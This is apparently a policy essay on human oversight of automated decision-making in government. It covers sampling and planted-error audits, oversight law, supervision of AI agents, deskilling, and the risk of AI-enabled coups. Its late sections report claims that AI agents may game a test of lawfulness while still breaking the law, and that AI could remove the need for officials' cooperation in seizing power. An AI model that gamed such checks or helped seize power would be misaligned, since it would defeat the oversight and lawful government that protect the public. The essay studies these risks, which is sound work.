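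None of the policies Green surveyed required testing how people and an algorithm work together before adopting it. Under such a rule, Australia could not have introduced its home-care algorithm on the evidence it had, because the trials did not test what happens when assessors must accept the algorithm's result.

But advance review depends on the agency telling the truth. The department behind Robodebt removed the references to averaging from the proposal it sent to Cabinet, and might have left them out of a public report too. Advance review also can't catch faults that develop later, like the failed database queries in Allegheny. Green therefore wants agencies to keep monitoring after adoption, which still requires officials who can recognise an error.

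### Deciding some cases without the machine

An agency could have officials decide a random share of its cases before they see the software's result. If the benefits agency with 10,000 decisions a year did this for 5 percent of them, each of its ten reviewers would decide 50 cases a year from scratch, or about one a week.

Having each reviewer decide one case a week without seeing the software's answer mainly protects expertise, because reviewers keep practising the whole judgment. When the official and the software disagree, a senior colleague can decide the case again without knowing which answer came from which. The agency then learns how often each is wrong, which it can't learn from override rates. If a case takes three hours, 500 cases a year would take 1,500 hours, or nearly one full-time post, before counting the time spent on disputed cases. The colonoscopy studies can't show whether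 one case a week is enough to maintain a skill, because the doctors in them never stopped practising.

Public agencies already do something similar to check accuracy. People in Massachusetts mark a tenth of the essays that software has scored, and American states reinvestigate a random sample of food-stamp cases. Neither check is designed to keep anyone in practice, so the results provide little evidence about whether the method preserves skill.

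A less demanding version is to make officials record a provisional decision before they see the software's recommendation. Green cites experiments in which this improved how well people used an algorithm's advice. It may work less well in a busy office, where a caseworker could enter the first answer that comes to mind and wait for the software's.

### How many cases to review

Random cases can also expose a fault in the software, if there are enough of them. If a fault affects a share p of all cases, a random case escapes it with probability 1 − p, and n random cases all escape it with probability (1 − p)^n. To be 95 percent sure of meeting at least one faulty case, the agency has to bring that probability down to 0.05, so it needs

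n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For a fault that affects 1 percent of cases, n is 299, so the agency's 500 unaided cases would be enough. For a fault that affects one case in 1,000, the agency would need 2,995.

But a reviewer can look at a faulty case without recognising the fault. If reviewers recognise it in a share r of the faulty cases they review, p in the formula becomes p × r. The table gives the number of cases the agency then has to review to be 95 percent sure that somebody recognises the fault at least once, assuming that each case is an independent chance to do so.

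| Cases with the fault | Reviewers recognise all | Recognise 60% | Recognise 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 49 | 149 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 | 14,978 |

If the recognition rate falls from 60 to 20 percent, the agency has to review about three times as many cases to have the same chance of finding the fault. If each review takes three hours, reviewing the sample for a fault that affects 1 percent of cases takes about 4,500 hours instead of 1,500.

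People can come across a fault without recognising it. In Massachusetts, people re-marked 75,000 essays, apparently without exposing the scoring fault, although a random sample of roughly 1,600 would very probably have included a faulty score.

The formula also assumes that the agency samples from all its cases, including those the software refused and those no official saw. A sample of open files would have missed the Australian jobseekers whom the questionnaire wrongly classed as ready for work. Where staff already suspect that the software fails a small group, random sampling is wasteful. If an aged care agency wants to know how its tool treats people with motor neurone disease, it should pull the files of ten people with the disease.

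### Planting errors

To measure how many errors reviewers catch, an agency needs cases in which it already knows the right answer. It can make some. A small team prepares fictional applications, gives each a wrong result of a kind the software might plausibly produce, and slips them into the ordinary queue. If reviewers correct 60 of 100 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 60 percent, with a standard error of

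√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049.

The true rate is therefore probably between 50 and 70 percent. That is precise enough for the agency to judge whether its reviewers as a group are useful, but not to rank individual reviewers. With ten planted errors each, one reviewer could by chance find eight and an equally good colleague five or six.

Planted errors can also help show which part of oversight capacity is weak. If reviewers catch far fewer on busy days, they are short of time. If they miss errors that contradict a document they never opened, they may lack easy access to the file. If newcomers miss what veterans find, a lack of expertise is the more likely problem. Telling reviewers afterwards which errors they missed also gives them feedback they rarely get from real cases.

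For years, airports have used software that inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. This tests how well people spot a threat rather than how well they correct a computer's decision, but it shows that a large public operation can plant test cases every day. In an audit toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), *Human review* lists similar "mystery shopping" exercises, in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information, as an option organisations may consider.

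The team that prepares the cases can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of. Colorado's staff would have had to think of an unlawful income limit for cancer patients before they could test whether reviewers noticed one. Reviewers who know about the tests may also be more alert, which makes the detection rate look too high. Some will resent what feels like a trap. The agency also needs a reliable way to stop a planted case before it leads to a payment or a debt.

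### Rotation through full casework

Officials need to return to full casework from time to time, including the visit, the decision and the follow-up, because deciding cases on paper without AI doesn't let them see a client's kitchen or hear a client hesitate. Similarly, Bainbridge suggested that operators in industrial plants take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible.

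Suppose a council has ten caseworkers and rotates them so that one is always doing full casework without the software. Each would spend about five weeks a year on it. If a caseworker completes eight assessments a week with the software and five without it, the council loses three of its 80 weekly assessments, a little under 4 percent. Rotation preserves caseworkers' expertise and also keeps them informed, since those who have recently met applicants know what the software's inputs leave out.

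Five weeks may be too short for caseworkers to find out how an award worked, which is the feedback they most need. A council could let them keep a few clients for the whole year. New recruits probably need a longer first period without the software, because the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment learned little when an assistant wrote their code. The evidence for rotation among officials is indirect. The accountants who had forgotten how to handle fixed assets recovered much of the skill once they had to do the work again, but only after it had gone wrong.

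### Power to depart from a result in hardship

None of these measures helps an official who has to apply a result she can see is wrong. A hardship clause, like the one the Dutch parliament added in 2020, lets her depart from the result in extreme cases. The Ombudsman recommended a wider power for Australian home care.

Managers and bail judges who could override recommendations whenever they liked often made things worse, which is a reason to keep such a power narrow. A clause that allows overrides only in rare cases limits that damage and costs less than a general override. But staff may stop using the clause if it is too narrow, or if they have to write to a distant senior official every time.

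Green's objection also applies here. If officials often need to override an algorithm because it ignores something important, the agency should change the algorithm or stop using it. If the agency records each use of the clause and the reason for it, a pattern in those records may reveal the faulty rule, as it might have done in Arkansas.

Software can also leave authority with officials by giving them leads instead of decisions. The regional government of Valencia in Spain uses a system called SALER to flag possible irregularities in public procurement. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2025) describes how civil servants treat its alerts as a starting point and remain free to dismiss them. This approach suits fraud detection, where somebody has to investigate anyway, better than benefit awards, where officials cannot work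 out from an alert how many hours of help to give.

### Reasons for accepting a result

Officials may have the authority to reject a result but find it easier to accept it. The UK Home Office has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which it first piloted in 2016. IPIC applies rules written by people to the records of migrants who are liable to removal, including their health, criminal record and family, and recommends what enforcement staff should do next. The campaign group Privacy International obtained training manuals through freedom of information requests and reported in *Automating the hostile environment* (2025) that caseworkers have to enter an explanation to reject a recommendation but not to accept one, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

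If explaining a rejection takes five minutes, an officer who rejects ten of 100 recommendations spends 50 minutes more than a colleague who accepts them all. Privacy International argues that staff with targets and a backlog will be tempted to rubber-stamp the AI's recommendations. The manuals show that this incentive exists, but not how strongly staff respond to it.

The Home Office replies that IPIC only makes recommendations, that staff are encouraged to reject unsuitable ones, and that accepting one has no effect until somebody enters the action in another system. It told ICO investigators that the tool saves staff from searching for their next case. In November 2024 the ICO accepted that IPIC was not an automated decision-making tool, but it was ruling on a request for documents, not on whether the Home Office had complied with data protection law. Privacy International made a separate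 complaint about compliance in August 2025. The Home Office also says it tests IPIC every year on a random sample of data. These tests could reveal a faulty rule, but they do not check whether caseworkers would notice one.

An official who has to give reasons only when she disagrees with the tool is less free to disagree than the rules suggest. An agency could remove this imbalance by asking for a reason either way. In the example, reasons for the 90 acceptances would add seven and a half hours of work. Asking for them in a random tenth of acceptances would add 45 minutes, and staff would not know beforehand which ones they had to explain. The reasons are useful only if they are specific. An official can paste "Agree with recommendation" without opening the file, but a reason that cites a fact the tool did not display shows that she opened it.

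Some agencies have a good argument for making it harder for officials to reject a formula's result. Where the formula is usually right and overrides are usually wrong, requiring a little extra effort may prevent bad overrides. Allegheny requires a supervisor's approval to overrule its highest scores, and Green lists such requirements among the measures researchers still need to evaluate. But an agency that deliberately makes disagreement harder should not treat a low override rate as proof that its staff are content with the tool.

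### What the law requires

The oldest of the main rules on oversight is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions, such as when a national law authorises such decisions. Green regards "solely" as a loophole, because an agency can avoid the restriction by having someone click "approve".

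In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score for a woman who was then refused a loan, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The same reasoning might apply to a welfare agency whose officials nearly always follow a risk score. But the ruling doesn't address how well people check the scores they rely on.

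Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include deciding who qualifies for public benefits, marking students' work and assessing asylum claims.

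These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as these and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act's definition of AI also excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so Article 14 probably would not cover a system like Robodebt or Michigan's MiDAS, although Article 22 of the GDPR could.

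Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal agencies and sorts decisions by their likely impact. In the 2021 version that Green examined, a human had to make the final decision when the impact was high or very high. When it was very high, the directive also required recurring training and a way to verify that staff had completed it. Completing a course is easy to verify, but an official who has done so may still be unable to find a mistake.

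The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended the UK GDPR, and its main provisions on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026. According to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* (2026), the Act relaxes the earlier prohibition and relies more on safeguards. People can ask for information about a decision, give their side, contest the result and have a human intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

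The Act also defines "solely" more carefully. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the equivalent section for law enforcement, has the same test. The ICO's draft guidance expects a reviewer to have the authority, discretion and competence to change the outcome. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which covers recruitment, describes a manager who considers high-scoring applicants individually but rejects all the low scorers with a click. The ICO treats the decision as solely automated for the rejected applicants. Public agencies could easily do the same by examining the claims they pay and approving the refusals without examining them.

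How the British rules treat older government software is less clear. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, a law firm's commentary, interprets the draft as excluding systems that only apply rules set by people. But the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) says a system can be covered even if it doesn't involve AI. The ICO consulted on the draft until the end of May 2026 and plans to use the guidance for a statutory code of practice.

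None of these laws expressly requires an agency to measure its overseers' skill. A court might one day decide that overseeing a system "effectively" requires evidence that overseers catch its errors, but the AI Act does not spell out that requirement. British regulators have come closest to checking what reviewers do. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) reports that the ICO wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output. This is a sensible warning sign, but reviewers could avoid being flagged by writing careful reasons and still miss most of the errors.

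### Overseeing AI agents

All of these measures assume that an official looks at a finished result, which is not enough for AI agents that take many steps on their own. An agent that handles applications for home help might read the assessment, look up the applicant's savings, request a hospital letter, calculate the award and book a care agency. If it looks up the savings of another person with the same name, an official who sees only the final award can't tell.

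Small errors also add up over many steps. If an agent takes 20 steps in each case and gets 1 percent of steps wrong, independently of each other, then 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 percent, of cases contain at least one wrong step. Some of these errors will not affect the result. To find the ones that do, a reviewer has to examine complete cases, so reviewing the 299 cases in the earlier calculation means checking nearly 6,000 steps.

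*Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) examines whether government bodies are ready to oversee AI agents, drawing on interviews with six officials from six German federal, state and municipal agencies. In these agencies, separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility approve a project when it starts or changes, but seldom look at it again. Project teams often saw these units as opponents, and some cut back their plans before consulting them. Agents act too often for a separate unit to approve each action, so the paper argues that the departments using the agents have to take over much of the continuous oversight.

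Schmitz and colleagues say agencies need to divide responsibility between the units an AI agent's work passes through, make its actions visible while it runs, test it on the actual task before launch, protect it against attack, and have someone independent audit the whole arrangement. They also recommend that developers design monitoring screens with the public servants who will use them. For home help, the screen might show "savings checked: £4,200, account of Mary Jones, born 1944" instead of a technical log entry, so that a caseworker could spot that the agent had checked the wrong Mary Jones.

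This would protect the information officials need and give oversight to people who know the work, but it would also give them more to do. The interviewees described colleagues who already had very heavy workloads and saw supervising imperfect digital tools as one more burden. Schmitz and colleagues would also keep some oversight at the centre, because working with agents may influence how these officials use their own discretion. Their proposals are untested. All six interviewees had taken a course on AI in the public sector coordinated by one of the researchers, so they probably know more about the subject than most officials.

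Old computer systems will make it harder for officials to check AI. In June 2026, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* found that outdated systems were common across the UK public sector, which also needed more people with the right digital skills. An agent's log cannot include a phone call or a letter in a paper file. Schmitz and colleagues therefore advise developers not to assume they can observe the whole process, and to let a person take over when automated monitoring is not enough. That person will need to know how to finish the case by hand.

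## What dependence on automated administration means for the state in the long run

An agency that has lost the staff who could finish a case by hand may be able to hire replacements from another agency, but there will be few left to hire if most agencies have automated the same kind of work. Dependence on software can therefore cause problems for a whole state that a single office would not have. There is much less evidence on these problems than on individual services, and some of the arguments concern AI systems that governments have barely begun to use.

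### Going back to human decisions

Suppose software decides 200,000 benefit claims a year, which would otherwise take 500 caseworkers. The government discovers a serious fault and wants people to decide the claims again. Each trained caseworker can train two newcomers a year. If the agency kept 50 caseworkers, it will have 150 after one year and 450 after two, and will reach 500 during the third. If it kept only five, it will reach 500 during the fifth year. If it kept nobody, it will have to work out how to do the job from manuals and old files.

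Until then, the agency has to go on using the faulty software or leave people unpaid. It may therefore tolerate a fault it knows about. Going back to human decisions is worthwhile only if

H × T > R,

where H is the harm the fault does each year, T is the number of years it would otherwise last, and R is the cost of going back. Say the fault costs claimants £5 million a year and the supplier needs two years to repair it, so that waiting costs £10 million. If the caseworkers are still in their jobs, going back might cost £3 million, and the government should do it. If it has to recruit and train 500 people at £50,000 each, going back costs £25 million and waiting is cheaper, although the fault is just as bad.

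Governments have sometimes gone back to human judgment easily, as England did with its exam grades and New Hampshire with its essay marking. In both cases people had kept practicing the skill, since English schools had graded every pupil themselves and New Hampshire's teachers presumably still read essays. The accounting firm's staff had not, and they were still relearning theirs two years after the firm dropped its program. Colorado has lived with known defects for much longer, but mainly because its code is so entangled, not because it ran out of caseworkers. It is reasonable to extrapolate from the accounting firm that a state could become unable to go back for lack of trained people, but none of the governments described so far has reached that point.

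The loss of skill can begin before any software arrives. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". When firms and workers expect machines to take over a task, they have less reason to invest in the skill, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more necessary. The paper describes this effect for the economy as a whole and does not measure it. A council that expects to automate its assessments in three years would have the same reason not to train new assessors.

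Dependence on a supplier can also make it hard to return to manual procedures. Schmitz and Bryson point out that a provider may go bankrupt or lose interest in a product, and that a system a government cannot do without could become a tool of blackmail. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that contractors helped develop 72 percent of the US federal government's fully deployed AI uses for which agencies gave this information. But nearly 60 percent of uses with a known status were still pilots or had not reached deployment, so agencies can still decide which manual procedures to keep for those uses.

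### When every case has the same error

Suppose 1,000 officials each award home help to 100 people a year. Some officials are generous and others strict, and their leanings average zero, with a standard deviation of two hours a week. If the leanings are independent, the average award will typically be wrong by 2/√1000, or about 0.06 hours. Over 100,000 people, that is about 6,300 hours a week too many or too few. A single rule that is two hours too strict would give the same people 200,000 hours a week too few, because every error is in the same direction.

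Real officials share manuals, managers and training, so their errors are not independent. If the correlation between any two officials' errors is ρ, the average award is typically wrong by

σ × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ),

where σ is the standard deviation of their leanings and n is the number of officials. With ρ = 0.2, this gives 0.9 hours instead of 0.06. Having many officials then removes a little over half of the two-hour error instead of nearly all of it. In Michigan, staff and software both averaged quarterly wages, so adding staff did little to cancel out that error.

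Leaving the decision to an official does not make an individual award more accurate. A strict official may cut a claimant's award by two hours, just as a strict rule may. But the claimant can compare the official's award with a neighbour's, and a second official may well disagree with the first. Under the rule, her neighbour loses two hours as well, and a new assessment gives the same result.

A uniform error is also easier to find and repair once someone looks for it, as with Colorado's unlawful income limit. Suppose an auditor can work out the right award for any file, give or take four hours. The average error over 64 files then has a standard error of 4/√64, or half an hour, which is small enough for her to detect a two-hour bias in the rule. The agency can then correct all 100,000 awards by changing the rule. If 1,000 officials made the awards instead, she would need 64 files from each,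 or 64,000 in all, to find out which officials are two hours too strict, and the agency would have to correct them one by one.

An auditor can catch errors in the rule only if she learned what a correct award is from some other source. If she learned it from the software's own results, as newer Australian assessors may be doing, she will find nothing wrong. Errors repeated across many cases are therefore most dangerous when officials have also lost the expertise to recognize them.

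Errors could also spread between agencies. Schmitz and Bryson describe a market in which a few global providers sell increasingly general-purpose systems. If a welfare agency and the body that hears appeals against it both used the same language model, the appeal might repeat the original mistake. It is mathematically certain that a second check catches fewer errors when both systems tend to make the same ones, but how similar the mistakes of different agencies' AI systems will be is still a guess.

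Officials differ in their moral outlook as well as their generosity. Schmitz and Bryson draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that these differences help keep a bureaucracy stable, because civil servants correct one another and some will question an instruction or blow the whistle. This benefit comes from people disagreeing about what is right, so a more capable computer would not replace it. If many copies of one system do the work, there is only one outlook among them.

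### Officials who can refuse

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that rulers have had reasons to educate people and extend their rights because states depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and staff. Even dictators need people to run their security services. If AI did most of the work, produced most of the taxable income and ran the security forces, rulers would need their citizens much less and would have less reason to serve them. Elections might continue but decide very little. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to appeal to governments partly because, when it works as intended, it does not take bribes, build a power base or challenge orders out of personal conviction.

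There is some evidence that a state's dependence on its citizens affects how it treats them. Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and tend to be less responsive to people they hardly need to tax. But oil states differ from other states in many ways, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The claim that a state could do without its citizens' work altogether is a forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Software that awards home help does not reduce a government's need for taxpayers, so the narrower claim about staff matters most for public services.

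Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone who wants to seize power illegally now needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, but that AI could make their cooperation unnecessary.

On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and ordered troops to drag lawmakers out of parliament (I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*). Troops hesitated when citizens blocked them with their bare hands, which gave lawmakers time to gather and vote the decree down (The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader*). According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, several commanders also refused orders, which probably prevented something worse. Martial law ended after six hours, and the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the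 following April.

But others obeyed. Troops broke windows to force their way into the Assembly and police blocked lawmakers from entering, according to a professor quoted by The Korea Times (2024). Citizens, lawmakers and judges also resisted Yoon, so nobody can say how much the refusals contributed to the outcome. The case is good evidence that people sometimes refuse, but weaker evidence that their refusal is decisive.

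How much protection officials give depends on how many of them have to refuse. Suppose an unlawful order needs 100 officials, each with an independent 5 percent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99 percent. If one refusal is enough to expose the order, the officials are a far better safeguard than 100 copies of an AI model with the same 5 percent chance, because the copies will tend to refuse or comply together. But if the order fails only when 25 refuse, the officials will almost never stop it, while the AI copies would still stop it about 5 percent of the time.

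Robodebt was closer to the second situation, since several officials objected and the scheme continued anyway. Officials can also use their freedom against a good law, as the Boston housing clerks did when they lost files to resist racial integration. Schmitz and Bryson accept that a civil service that is better at carrying out elected governments' decisions quickly may be worse at resisting extreme ones.

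### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Since officials do not reliably refuse illegal orders, some legal scholars want AI to do so. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government be required to refuse illegal actions, whoever orders them. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which would obey the law only to keep their principals out of trouble.

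In one example, a prisoner needs daily medicine to save his sight. A warden who wants to punish him for a disrespectful remark forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine, and the damage is permanent. Under American law, the prisoner can sue the warden. If an AI agent running the prison did the same thing, he might have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a legal person, the medical staff were deceived, and the state may be immune. At a workshop on law-following AI in Cambridge in August 2025, attended by more than forty scholars, few disputed that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than its human officials (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*).

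At least one developer has adopted part of the idea. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, says that people who seized power illegitimately used to need many others to cooperate. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. This statement of Anthropic's intentions doesn't establish what Claude would do under a government's orders.

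The least certain premise is that such designs work. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that current training methods give no strong guarantee that an advanced agent will do what its user intends, even when the user wants it to obey the law. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that AI agents repeatedly find shortcuts that satisfy a measurement without achieving its purpose, so an agent might pass a test of lawfulness and still break the law.

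Even an AI agent that followed the law perfectly would not have protected the Dutch parents who had to repay years of childcare benefit. As long as the courts upheld the all-or-nothing rule, an agent that correctly predicted their rulings would have applied the rule to every family. Such an agent might have done better with Australia's Robodebt scheme, because the department's own lawyers had advised that income averaging conflicted with the law.

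Strict obedience would also remove some leniency that most people would want to keep, such as the Danish caseworker's decision to ask Lene for fewer job applications than the rules required. The workshop's participants discussed how people often resent perfect enforcement, even of laws they approve of, and how automation could enforce rules more aggressively than legislators ever expected. They did not agree on how strictly an agent should obey the law, or whether it should follow a law's wording or its purpose.

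### The cost of falling behind

Adopting AI slowly to avoid these problems has its own dangers. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) argues that the US government is falling behind private companies and may become unable to oversee them. The gap in capability can grow even if the government's delay stays the same. Suppose AI's capability doubles every year and a regulator is always two years behind the companies it supervises. If the companies' systems score 4 and the regulator's score 1, two years later the scores are 16 and 4, and the gap has grown from 3 to 12.

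O'Keefe and colleagues argue against banning government use of AI. As private AI systems become more capable, people may no longer be able to judge those systems' actions without help, so regulators may need trusted AI to check them.

Vaintrob gives some evidence that the public sector lags in adopting AI. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to be related to AI, and public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did. Since then, federal agencies have reported more than 3,600 uses of AI for 2025. Brookings puts this at 69 percent more than the year before, though clearer reporting guidance probably explains part of the rise. The claim that a slower government would lose control over companies is still a prediction.

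Vaintrob also argues that delay makes a rushed adoption more likely. After a crisis or a sudden change in political priorities, agencies may buy powerful systems quickly and test them too little. Agencies that start earlier have time to build up their own experts and try systems out on a small scale. But she also sees dangers in haste, such as the risk that whoever controls a government's AI could lock in behaviour that is very hard to change later.

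The case for adopting AI quickly is strongest for regulators of technology companies, who need to understand what those companies' systems are doing. It is much weaker for a council that awards home help, because the circumstances of the people it assesses are not changing faster each year. An agency can also adopt AI without dismissing the people who know the work. It could use AI to search files and check its own decisions for patterns of error while its caseworkers continue to visit people and decide cases.

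Safeguards in the United States have not kept up even with the present pace of automation. Federal agencies must report on testing, monitoring and appeals for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is the principal basis for an important decision. Brookings found that some of this information was missing for more than 85 percent of the high-impact systems in use in 2025.
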